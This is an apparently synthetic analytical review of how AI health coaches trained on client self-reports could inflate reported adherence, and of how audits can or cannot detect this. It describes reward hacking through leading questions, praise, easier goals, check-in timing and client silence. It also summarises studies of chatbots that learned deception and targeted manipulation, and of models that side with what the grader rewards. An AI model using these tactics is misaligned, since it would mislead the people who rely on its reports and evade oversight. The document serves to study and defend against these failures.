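The first study comes close to testing a coach's check-ins, because students also answered daily questions about their activity in the activity week and about their sleep in the other week. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −470 to 310 steps for the combined effect of the questions and the apparent monitoring. The average effect in the physical activity trials, 0.21 standard deviations, would have been about 470 steps here, which looks unlikely. The study was too small to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or about 135 steps.

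These students were already fairly active and hadn't asked for help. People who want to change may react more. On the other hand, *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity to the measurement* (König, Pasko and colleagues, 2024, cited by Häusser and colleagues) found that adding a researcher's attention made no difference among 252 people with their own activity trackers. Many clients of a coach built into a watch will also be used to tracking.

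### When the answers drift

To tell whether being asked changes what people do or only what they say, researchers need reports and sensor readings for the same minutes, over several days. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses both, from 315 US adults who wore a motion sensor on the thigh for seven days. A phone prompted them five times a day to report how many minutes they had spent sitting, standing and in light, moderate or vigorous activity. The researchers randomly assigned 148 people to report on the past 120 minutes and 167 on the past five. Participants answered 93% of the prompts.

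Toledo and colleagues converted the reports and sensor readings to minutes per hour. They then modelled the gap between them, reported minus measured, as a curve:

gap on day *d* = *g* + *b*₁*d* + *b*₂*d*²

The first day is day 0, so *g* is the gap at the start. The coefficient *b*₁ is the initial daily change in the gap, and *b*₂ allows that rate to change over time. If people always overstate their activity by the same amount, both coefficients are zero, however large the overstatement. Coefficients that differ from zero indicate reporting reactivity. The model also allowed for differences between people and between days of the week.

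| Report | Gap on day 0 | Gap on day 3 | Gap on day 6 | *b*₁ (95% confidence interval) | *b*₂ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, past 120 minutes | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 | −1.91 (−2.93 to −0.90) | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.44) |
| Activity, past 5 minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 | −0.05 (−1.50 to 1.40) | −0.04 (−0.27 to 0.20) |
| Sitting, past 120 minutes | −8.0 | −5.5 | −6.3 | 1.40 (0.20 to 2.61) | −0.19 (−0.38 to 0.01) |
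| Sitting, past 5 minutes | −2.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | −1.17 (−2.88 to 0.53) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.46) |

For activity over the past 120 minutes, the formula gives an overstatement of about 12 minutes per hour on day 3 (15.16 − 1.91 × 3 + 0.28 × 9), three minutes less than on the first day. The overstatement then partly grew back. The sensor showed little change in how active people were, so the change was in their answers rather than their behaviour. Reports of sitting drifted in a similar way, with people understating it most on the first day.

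Toledo and colleagues found no statistically detectable drift in the five-minute reports. The two versions differed significantly, but the evidence for the difference isn't overwhelming (*P* = 0.04 for *b*₁ and 0.03 for *b*₂ for activity). From the first day to the last, the activity gap shrank slightly more in the five-minute version, by 1.7 minutes per hour compared with 1.5, but that version lacked the sharp dip in the middle of the week.

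The five-minute reports of activity also differed more from the sensor readings. People reported about 25 active minutes per hour when the sensor recorded about six. Some of that gap arose because the sensor counted only stepping as activity, while people could include chores that involve few steps. A large but steady gap distorts a coach's ranking of messages less than a smaller gap that varies, as long as reports still rise when activity does.

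The drift may have occurred because people became better at judging time, changed their minds about what counts as activity, stopped trying to make a good impression, or grew tired of the questions later in the week. The study didn't measure any of these. Toledo and colleagues also cite an analysis of nine clinical studies with 454 participants in which people kept answering about 80% of prompts, but with less and less care.

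The flat sensor readings suggest that five prompts a day didn't produce a temporary burst of activity. They can't rule out a lasting increase that began on the first day, because every participant wore a sensor and answered questions. Other studies have found short bursts. In one cited by Toledo and colleagues, women at higher risk of heart disease took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later days.

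### How a coach should ask

A drift of three minutes per hour adds up to about 50 minutes of reported activity over a 16-hour waking day. PEARL's advantage over random nudges in the first month was 218 steps a day, or roughly two minutes of walking. If a coach tried one message on a client's first day and another on the fourth, the drift could easily hide a difference of that size.

The simplest protection is to compare messages sent at the same stage of coaching. A coach that learns will send the messages it rates highest more often over time, so its model should also include how long the client has been answering questions. In a model like the one in MiWaves, drift in the reports that is the same after every message then affects only the baseline. Ignoring the first few days of reports would also help, though *Physical Activity Measurement Reactivity Among Midlife Adults With Elevated Risk*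 notes that discarding early days makes estimates less precise.

A coach should not always ask about the past five minutes, because such questions can estimate how active someone is in general but not whether they did what they agreed to do. Five of these questions cover only 25 minutes of the day, and with random timing, at least one would overlap a 20-minute walk on only about one day in eight.

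For an agreed walk, the coach could instead ask a specific question soon after the walk was due, such as "Did you walk for 20 minutes before dinner?" The client wouldn't have to add up two hours of mixed activity or decide each time what counts. The study didn't test this kind of question, so this advice is inferred from the finding about long windows. The coach should also keep the wording and timing the same after every message, or it may mistake the effect of a question for the effect of a message.

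DiTomasso and Colameco (1982), in *Patient Self-Monitoring of Behavior*, told family doctors to praise patients for accurate records, not for "good data", because patients might then hide problems for fear of disappointing the doctor. They also recommended that someone else, such as a spouse, check the records at random. Patients should know that checks will happen but not when, since their records agree better with an observer's when they know about the checks. A coach that audits a few check-ins could tell all its clients about the audits for the same reason.

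### Questions that come with goals and praise

In most of these studies, nobody set participants a goal, congratulated them on a good answer or asked what went wrong after a bad one. A coach does all of this, which could strengthen either kind of reactivity.

Being asked about a goal could well make people do more. In *Self reinforcement effects* (Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues, 1985), people set goals for studying and rewarded themselves for meeting them. Setting goals helped only when other people knew about them, and the rewards added nothing. An AI coach has a record of the client's goal and asks about it, but it is unclear whether this has the same effect as another person knowing the goal.

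A trial of coaching to reduce sitting time in people with type 2 diabetes also suggests that coaching and measurement reinforce each other. *The Regulate your Sitting Time (RESIT) intervention for reducing sitting time* reports that, after three months, 77% of coached participants who answered a questionnaire agreed that the study's measurements had motivated them to change, compared with 29% of the control group. After six months, the figures were 73% and 41%. But these are also self-reports, and people who like their coach may rate everything in the study more favorably.

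An audience also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the 2026 study, people answering neutral questions on a phone overstated their activity less after a few days. They might keep overstating it as much if a coach complimented every high answer, as the Delft coach did.

Researchers could give all clients a step counter without a display and randomly assign them to receive no questions, neutral questions, or questions with goals and praise. Differences in step counts between the groups would show how much the questions change behaviour. In the two groups that answer questions, comparing clients' reports with their step counts would show whether goals and praise make the answers less accurate.

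## Whether a coach can raise reports without changing behaviour

A coach that learns from its clients' answers can drift towards the wordings that distort those answers most, because its reward rises whenever more clients say "yes", whatever their reason. A coach with a fixed script also distorts answers, but its wording does not change in response to them.

Suppose 40% of clients take the walk they agreed to, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, so that half of all check-ins report success. The table shows two ways the coach could change:

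| | Clients who walk | *f* | Clients who say they walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 0.20 | 38% + 12% = 50% |
| The coach gets more people walking | 50% | 0.20 | 47.5% + 10% = 57.5% |
| The coach makes false yeses more common | 40% | 0.50 | 38% + 30% = 68% |

The last two rows match coaches A and B in the discussion of audits, but here a single coach can become either one. A learner rewarded on reports will favour the version in the last row. With only 100 answers to each version, the version that gets nobody walking has the higher average about 94% of the time. *f* does not have to reach 0.50, because any value above 0.325 gives that version a higher expected average than the version that helps.

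Under the formula for the expected report, *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, raising *p* by one point adds *s* − *f*, or 0.75 points at the start. Raising *f* by one point adds 1 − *p*, or 0.60 points, so getting people to walk raises reports slightly more at first. That advantage shrinks as false yeses become more common, because more of the people the coach persuades to walk would have said "yes" anyway. Once *f* passes 0.35, another point of *f* adds more than another point of *p*. Among clients who walk only 10% of the time, raising *f* adds more from the beginning (0.90 points against 0.75), so the incentive to encourage false yeses is strongest with the clients who most need help.

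The same reward can penalize a coach for doing well. Suppose the coach gets 45% of clients walking and also makes them comfortable admitting lapses, so that *f* falls to 0.05. Only 45.5% of clients now report a walk, so the coach earns a lower reward than when it started.

The answer depends largely on whether behaviour or candour is easier to change. PEARL's learned nudges raised step counts by less than 4%, while *f* differed by more than 20 points between HIV-prevention trials with almost identical self-reports. The comparison is loose, because those trials enrolled different people and nobody was trying to change *f*, but it suggests that candour can vary widely.

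### Ordinary habits that inflate reports

Reports can rise without a change in behaviour even if the designer is honest and the coach does not intend to deceive. The algorithm repeats whatever tends to come before a "yes", which includes several ordinary coaching habits.

A coach that asks "How was your walk?" assumes that the client took one. A client who stayed at home has to correct the coach or give a polite answer such as "fine, thanks", which the software may record as a success. "Did you get out, or did something get in the way?" makes either answer easy. Even a neutral question may work differently in a chat. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) cites decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers, tried to make a good impression on them, and answered a question differently when a computer asked it directly than when it appeared in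 a form.

Their own study analysed 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial of a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers. When participants hesitated over a decision, the chatbot asked again, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubts. The study can't show that this pressure caused the doubts. But a coach that answers "sort of" with "so did you manage it?" could well get a "yes" that the client doesn't quite mean.

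Praise for success is standard practice. Albers and colleagues explain that the compliments the Delft coach gave for high effort came from motivational interviewing, an established counselling method. Clients can also fear disappointing a coach who never expresses disappointment. Mitchell (2021), in *Enabling Automated, Conversational Health Coaching with Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed a client who had been eating badly while unwell. The client's coach, a woman, had not complained, but the client said, "I felt like I can't let her down."

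Telling a language model to limit its praise may not work. The career chatbot's designers instructed it not to flatter people, but Nepal and colleagues found that it praised them in half of its turns.

A coach can raise reported success by setting easier or vaguer goals, even if clients answer truthfully. If "walk for 20 minutes before dinner" becomes "try to be a bit more active", a client who only took the stairs can truthfully say "yes". That "yes" is false when measured against the original goal, so *f* has gone up. Vague goals also leave more to the client's judgement, and clients tend to judge themselves generously. In a four-week study of an app that suggested nutrition goals to people with diabetes, Mitchell found that users were consistently more optimistic than experts about whether they had met their goals.

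A coach that decides when to ask can also raise reported adherence by asking about the days when the client is most likely to comply. Suppose a client walks on 60% of weekend days and 30% of weekdays, which is 39% of days overall. A coach that asks only on Sunday and Monday mornings about the day before will record 60%, even if every answer is true.

### Clients who stop answering

A coach also gains if the clients who fail stop replying. In the opening example, a hundred check-ins produce 50 yeses and 50 noes. If half of the clients who would have said "no" don't answer, and the software leaves them out of the average, it rises from 50% to 67% (50 out of 75). That is almost as good for the coach as raising *f* to 0.50.

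Follow-up questions could raise reported adherence without changing behaviour. A chatbot that Mitchell designed responded to a "no" by asking what had got in the way and how the client might overcome it the next day. These questions are sensible, but they make failure more work to report. If they drove away the clients they were meant to help, a learner that ignores missing replies would receive a higher reward.

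Counting unanswered check-ins as failures removes that incentive but rewards the coach for getting more check-ins answered. Suppose clients answer 60% of check-ins and half of their answers are "yes", so the score is 30%. If reminders raise the answer rate to 90% and half of the answers are still "yes", the score rises to 45%, even though clients' adherence hasn't changed.

In a study reported in *Exploring the Role of Common Model of Cognition in Designing Adaptive Coaching* (Mohan, 2020), sixty people chose a goal, such as walking every day or eating more vegetables, and logged success or failure for 28 days in an app called PARCoach. They couldn't fill in earlier days. If someone logged nothing, the app recorded an absence, and the analysis treated the behaviour as not completed. Towards the end, only 20 to 30 people were reporting on a given day.

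Twelve participants received no reminders, and the rest received 7 or 14 over the four weeks. On a given day, the odds of reporting a success were about 11 times as high in the 14-reminder group as in the group with no reminders, and the odds of reporting anything were about 13 times as high. Reminders also increased reports of failure.

Reminders may have improved compliance, as Mohan concludes, but some of the extra successes could be walks that people would have taken without a reminder and not logged. The study had no sensors to distinguish extra walking from extra logging. Surveys at the start and end found no significant change in participants' weight, activity or eating, though four weeks may be too short for one to appear.

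The study provides some evidence that silence wasn't simply hidden failure. People who had recently rated their chosen behaviour as difficult logged more failures and fewer successes, but they were no more likely to go silent. But people gave these ratings when they logged a day, so anyone who had given up altogether supplied no recent ones. Ratings of difficulty, confidence and attitude together explained about 21% of the variation in failure reports and only 0.2% of the variation in absences. They would therefore have been almost no use to a team trying to correct for silence by giving more weight to clients who resembled the silent ones but still reported.

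### When one coach's clients report more success

Mitchell also compared a chatbot with human coaches over two weeks of text messages. The 23 participants had type 2 diabetes and came from low-income communities. A researcher ran the chatbot by hand, choosing replies from a fixed script. Four professional health coaches started from the same protocol but departed from it, as they were allowed to.

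| | Scripted chatbot | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 13 | 10 |
| People interviewed at the end | 12 | 6 |
| Reported goal attainment, both weeks | 80.8% | 36.4% |
| Week 1 | 80.4% | 25.0% |
| Week 2 | 81.4% | 42.9% |

Mitchell took these figures from the text messages, counting the exchanges in which a coach asked about the goal and the client clearly said whether they had met it. The study did not measure what anyone ate or did. A learner choosing between the two coaches on these figures would still choose the chatbot.

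If *s* is 0.95, very different explanations fit the same numbers. If *f* was 0.10 in both groups, 83% of the chatbot's users and 31% of the human coaches' clients met their goals. If 30% of each group met their goals, *f* was 0.75 with the chatbot and 0.11 with the human coaches.

Even if the first explanation is right, the chatbot may not have changed more behaviour, because the two groups had different goals. Mitchell considers this the more plausible cause. The chatbot always offered a menu of goals, so its users could pick an easy one, while the human coaches may have pushed their clients towards harder ones.

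Outsiders can't easily judge how difficult a goal is, though. One coach thought a client had chosen the goal of filling half her plate with vegetables because she already ate that way, but the client told the interviewer that she didn't normally eat salad every day.

Mitchell also thinks the chatbot's users may have been more comfortable overstating their success. The human coaches could look at clients' meal logs, which may have discouraged exaggeration. This explanation would conflict with the virtual-interviewer experiment, in which people disclosed more when they thought no human was involved. But both groups in Mitchell's study were told to expect a person to read their messages.

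The two kinds of coach also collected answers differently. When one user wrote that they had missed lunch and eaten dinner late, the chatbot asked them to reply "yes" or "no". The human coaches often received short replies they couldn't interpret, and Mitchell's count included only clear answers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, given that there were so few people and four of the 10 human-coached participants were missing from the final interviews.

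A larger pair of trials leaves similar doubts. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, followed students at a UK business school for ten months. One trial randomly assigned them to a human coach or no coach, and a later trial assigned others to an AI coach or no coach. Average goal-attainment scores changed as follows:

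| Group | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 27.7 | 41.2 | 13.5 |
| No coach, same trial | 26.0 | 37.7 | 11.8 |
| AI coach | 26.1 | 41.1 | 15.1 |
| No coach, same trial | 27.2 | 35.0 | 7.8 |

Students knew whether they had a coach, so coached students had more reason to show progress. The analysis also included only students who submitted data all eight times. In the AI trial, that was 148 of 268, and students who were making no progress on their goals may have been the most likely to stop submitting data.

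Smoking reports are less accurate in treatment trials, which may indicate the direction of such errors. But that comparison is between studies, so it doesn't show that treatment made anyone less candid. Coaching could even improve accuracy, for example by teaching people what a portion of vegetables looks like. To find out how coaching affects accuracy, researchers need trials that collect both reports and an objective measure from coached and uncoached people.

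### Language models trained on approval

Most evidence that software can learn to exploit the people who score it comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, then repeated the process with the updated version. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

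| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

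The booking assistant is the closest example to a coach inflating reports. Users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so the chatbot could raise its score without booking anything. In the advice setting, users' later ratings depended on what they had done, and the chatbot did change their behaviour. Training therefore favoured whatever raised the rating, whether or not it changed what users did. A coach rewarded on reports could likewise raise its score by changing users' behaviour or by changing only what they report.

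When the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while responding properly to everyone else. It identified the exploitable users from their background descriptions, even when these didn't call them gullible.

A coach that did this would be hard to detect from average reported adherence. If it raised *f* from 0.20 to 0.90 for 2% of clients, 40% of whom walk, reported adherence across all clients would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

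The remedies partly failed. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. Filtering out a coach's most blatant leading questions might similarly fail to stop it from suggesting easier goals.

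Meta has since tried a milder form of this training with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to the heart reactions that people left on messages from the company's chatbot. They then trained versions of the chatbot partly to score well on this model and tested them live, each on at least a million prompts. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts.

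The chatbot also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It had learned to do this because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

Asking fewer follow-up questions could be especially harmful in a coach, because a follow-up question is often what leads a client to explain that "yes" meant half a walk. The reward model's predictions weren't at fault, since its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave across 10 earlier versions of the chatbot. A reward model could predict clients' reports just as well and still train a coach to cut conversations short.

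Weaker training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With a third of the weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more hearts and didn't repeat its goodbyes, but "bye" still rose to 2.0% of replies and follow-up questions fell by about half. Han and colleagues measured what people liked, so their experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can get people to misreport what they did.

Simulated emotions can also serve as a reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user update an emotion score, on a scale of 0 to 100, after every reply, and rewarded a small language model according to the final score. The trained model's result on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. By default, the simulated user ran on the same language model in training and testing, so the gain may partly reflect learning what raises that simulator's scores.

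Mood is also a poor guide to adherence. A client who has skipped three walks may feel best on hearing that it doesn't matter.

Researchers are now training AI health coaches on simulated clients. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a coach and a client that learn together, with each of the coach's messages scored for quality on several five-point scales. These scores reward neither a client's claim of success nor a change in behaviour.

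Simulated clients can be used to test whether a coach inflates reports only if they misreport the way people do. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which presents simulated clients that have health conditions, lists this as an open problem because real people may ignore advice or claim changes they didn't make.

### Models that side with the grader

The chatbots above learned by trial and error which replies scored well. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, even in situations that did not come up in training.

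A reward-seeking model is hard to spot because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

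They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version largely followed whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. The researchers also measured a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests during training. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

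A coach built on a model like this might realise that its developers score it on how often clients say yes. It could then ask a new client leading questions on the first day, without first learning from thousands of check-ins that they raise its score. Nobody has shown this in coaching, and the o3 results come from versions without the safety training that a released model would have. But those results make it risky to assume that a coach needs a lot of data to learn to inflate reports.

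### How much of this applies to real coaches

One fair objection is that most of these users weren't people. Williams and colleagues accept this, but say that repeatedly deploying such models to real users would have been costly and possibly unethical. They argue that their findings matter if even a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback. They also cite a study in which training on human raters' judgements taught language models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

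Nepal and colleagues provide stronger support for the sceptic. The career chatbot praised people constantly, but the amount of flattery was not linked to any of the outcomes, which participants reported themselves in surveys. People who talked to the chatbot also reported less commitment to their career plans than people who answered similar questions in a form. Talking to a flattering chatbot evidently doesn't always make self-reports more positive. However, nobody had trained this chatbot to raise the answers, whereas a coach that learns from reports would keep whichever kinds of praise raised them.

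Real coaches have also learned from far less data than these chatbots. The therapy setting alone had 76,800 opening situations, while the Delft dataset covers 2,366 messages. But having little data to learn from protects clients only by making the coach less useful. If a helpful message and one that only inflates reports raise reported adherence by the same amount, the coach needs the same number of answers to discover either. A short list of approved messages gives better protection, because a coach that chooses among five types of persuasion can't invent a leading question.

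A coach can raise reports without changing behaviour even if most clients are honest. Honesty prevents only false answers, and an honest client can still meet an easier goal, answer on a good day or stop replying. In the pooled smoking studies, only about one in eight smokers claimed not to smoke, but a low *f* leaves more room for false answers to increase than a high one.

The risk of raising reports without changing behaviour therefore looks small for a coach that picks from a few vetted messages, asks everyone the same question on the same schedule and can't change the goal. It is much greater for a language model that controls the question, the praise, the timing and the goal, and learns from clients' answers how to adjust them.

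### An experiment with hidden step counts

None of these experiments trained a coach on real clients' reports while a sensor recorded what the clients did. A trial could do this by giving every client a step counter without a display, the same language-model coach and a goal of walking for 20 minutes each day. In one group, the coach would learn from clients' reports. In a second, it would learn from the step counts, which neither the clients nor the coach would mention in their conversations. In a third, the coach would not learn.

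Researchers could then estimate *s* and *f* for each group every week. If learning from reports inflates them, *f* should rise in the first group and stay roughly level in the other two. Researchers would need answers about roughly 195 missed walks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *f* from 0.20 to 0.325, the level at which inflation beats real help in the opening example. If 40% of clients walk, they would need about 325 check-ins per group, or more if each client supplies several. The coach would probably need many more check-ins than that to learn anything, so the trial's size would depend on how many the coach needs.

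The step counters would also record walks on days when the coach didn't ask or the client didn't answer. The researchers could then tell how much of any rise in reported adherence came from clients falsely saying yes, how much from the coach asking on days when clients were more likely to have walked, and how much from clients not answering when they hadn't. The researchers should let the coach negotiate the goal, as a real coach would, but keep scoring walks against the original 20 minutes.

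If *f* stayed level, they would need to check that the report-trained coach had raised its reward at all, because a coach that learned nothing would also leave *f* unchanged.

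## Whether occasional checks keep up with a coach that is learning

An audit measures how clients misreport under one version of a coach. If the coach keeps learning, its next update may change the wording, praise or timing of its messages, and the audited error rates may no longer apply.

### When the error rates are out of date

Suppose a team audits its coach in January and finds *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20. Clients report success at 57.5% of check-ins, which the misclassification formula corrects to 50%. By March the coach has learned new wording, and clients report success at 68% of check-ins. The team applies its January error rates:

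(0.68 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.64

It concludes that adherence has risen by 14 points. In fact, the new wording has raised *f* to 0.50, and 40% of clients are walking, down 10 points from January.

The correction has made matters worse. Raw reports rose by only 10.5 points, so a team that had never run an audit would have seen a smaller false improvement. If *s* stays the same, the error in the corrected figure is

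(*f*<sub>new</sub> − *f*<sub>old</sub>)(1 − *p*)/(*s* − *f*<sub>old</sub>)

which is 0.30 × 0.60/0.75, or 24 points. Dividing by the January slope magnifies the extra false yeses as if they were walks. Regression calibration and the difference estimator with its best *w* do slightly better, but with January's audits both still put adherence at 58%.

The old error rates still work if the coach has changed only what people do. If 60% of clients now walked and clients were as candid as before, 65% would report a walk, and the formula would correctly return 60%. But the team can't tell from the reports which case it is in, because 64% adherence with the old *f* and 40% adherence with the new *f* both produce 68% yeses.

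Researchers who use AI judges face the same problem when they reuse one set of error rates for two models. In a test with biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that the judges' slopes differed by about 0.3 between the two models, and that a shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The paper recommends estimating the slope separately for each model before sharing anything between them. The slopes for January's coach and March's coach also differ by 0.30 (0.75 and 0.45). With 200 audits of each coach, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the team would easily notice the change, but it would usually miss a change of 0.10.

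New random audits in March would correct the estimate. The March coach's clients answer the same way coach B's did in the earlier comparison, so the audits would give an *f* of 0.50 and a corrected figure of 40%.

The audits have to come from the current version of the coach, though. Suppose the team runs 23 audits a week and averages the last ten weeks to get a decent sample, while *f* climbs by two points a week to 0.50. The average *f* is then 0.41, which gives an estimate of (0.68 − 0.41)/0.54, or 50%. That is 10 points too high.

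Reward models have the same problem, and the usual solution is to collect new labels from each new policy and retrain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this for chatbots, using a trusted "gold" reward model to supply the true scores. Each round narrowed the gap between predicted and true scores, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and the gap never closed. Restarting each round from the original policy was most robust, though it left less room to optimise.

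### What it costs to audit each version

The number of audits a version needs depends on how much of people's behaviour their reports fail to explain. With the best *w*, and many more reports than audits, the squared standard error of a version's adherence is its unexplained variance divided by the number of audits, where

unexplained variance = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²)

and *r* is the correlation between reports and behaviour. For the January coach, *r* is 0.76 and the unexplained variance is 0.106. For the March coach, *r* is 0.47 and the unexplained variance is 0.186. An 80% chance of telling 50% from 40% at the 5% significance level therefore takes

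(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.106 + 0.186)/0.10² ≈ 230

audits of each version. The difference enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the number. The table keeps the error rates of the two coaches and moves the second one's adherence closer to 50%:

| True difference in adherence | Audits per version | Check-ins needed if the team audits one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 11,500 |
| 5 points | 920 | 46,000 |
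| 2 points | 5,800 | 290,000 |
| 1 point | 23,000 | 1.15 million |

In PEARL, learned nudges raised step counts by less than 4%, so many real improvements will probably fall in the lower half of this table.

Checking results for subgroups multiplies the number of audits again. If the team wants to know whether a version helps people over 70, who make up a tenth of its clients, it needs 230 audits in that group, or 2,300 random audits overall. It can avoid most of these by auditing older clients more often, but then each additional subgroup needs its own 230 audits.

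Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that auditing too few responses per group can leave a comparison between groups uncertain. An automatic scorer judged whether chatbots had made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompts. Its overall accuracy looked good, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% with one prompt to 33.3% with another. With only 48 audited responses per prompt, even that spread could have been chance. Crayton used those audits to correct an 11.3-point difference between two prompts and got 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes 292 true negatives per group. For a coach, that means finding 292 missed walks per version, which would take roughly 500 to 600 audits.

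Frequent updates make 230 audits per policy impractical. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Oralytics updated its policy weekly and MiWaves updated daily. Oralytics made about 11,000 decisions over some 40 weeks. If it had relied on self-reports, auditing 230 for each weekly policy would have meant checking about 9,200. MiWaves made 7,320 decisions in total, and 230 audits for each daily policy would have exceeded that number in 32 days.

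Updating the coach less often is a cleaner solution than treating a month of daily updates as one version. The coach probably changes little from one day to the next, but *f* may still rise over the month, and the team would again be averaging over that rise.

### Inflation among a few clients

Even a well-sized random audit can miss a coach that inflates reports from only a few people. A chatbot learned to do this with the 2% of simulated users it could exploit. In the earlier example, 40% of clients walked. If *f* rose from 0.20 to 0.90 for 2% of clients, the expected number of false yeses in 200 audits would rise only from 24 to 25.7, while chance moves the count by four or five in either direction. Detecting the change from the overall rate of false yeses would take about 24,000 audits of each version of the coach.

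If the team knew which clients were affected, it would need to audit about eight of them, which should turn up roughly five missed walks. The chance that at least four of those five clients would claim a walk is less than 1% at the ordinary *f* of 0.20 and 92% at 0.90.

The team therefore needs a way to guess where the inflation is. One option is to compare the coach's messages across clients, since a coach that treats a few clients differently has to say something different to them. Software can search the logs for unusual praise, leading questions or softened goals and send those conversations for extra checks. This would miss a coach that used the same words with everyone but chose vulnerable moments to use them.

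Targeted checks can find a problem but not measure how common it is. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels for a neutral prompt were right in an audit that oversampled difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced audit. A team needs to keep its random audits separate from its targeted ones, or weight the results to account for how the cases were chosen.

### Paying to see the reward

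A coach could instead decide for itself when a check is worth the cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fee *c*. The agent tries to minimise

total regret = Σ (*μ*\* − *R* + *cQ*)

where *μ*\* is the average reward of the best option, *R* is the reward obtained and *Q* is 1 if the agent paid to look. Ordinary learning methods don't help it decide when to look. Looking always costs something now and pays off only later, and a single observation rarely changes which option seems best, so an agent that considers one observation at a time stops too early.

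Paying for checks also slows learning. In the worst case, regret over *n* choices grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2/3</sup> instead of *n*<sup>1/2</sup>, so going from 100 choices to 10,000 multiplies regret by about 22 instead of 10.

Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. If observing the reward wasn't worthwhile today, it won't be tomorrow, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use what it would learn. This argument assumes that average rewards never change. In coaching, audit results become less useful as the coach's wording and its clients' candour change, so a team that followed this advice would stop auditing just as its error rates began to go out of date.

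*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measuring to learn an average reward, which eventually becomes unnecessary, and measuring a hidden condition that keeps changing, which an agent may have to do indefinitely, even once it understands how the condition changes. A user's candour is a condition of the second kind. The method also accounts for harm that a measurement can do later, such as a survey that annoys someone into ignoring the app. In the paper's physical-activity example, the measurement is the user's answer to a question about their commitment to being active. The method treats that answer as accurate, so it can help decide when to ask but not whether to believe the answer.

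In a related framework, the monitored Markov decision process, the agent always earns a reward but doesn't always see it, because a monitor, such as a human supervisor who goes home at night, determines whether the reward is visible. Likewise, when an audit is skipped, the coach doesn't find out whether its message worked. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that seeks out every reward it can observe and assumes the worst about any it never sees. A cautious coach could follow the same rule and drop any wording that no audit has covered.

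That would suit a library of 155 nudges. But a language model writes a new message almost every time, so it would have to infer the value of unaudited messages from audited ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) addresses this problem. The harder limitation is that Kazemipour and colleagues explicitly assume the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it. Audits roughly fit that assumption, but self-reports don't, because a false "yes" produces a wrong reward that looks correct.

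### Audits as a deterrent

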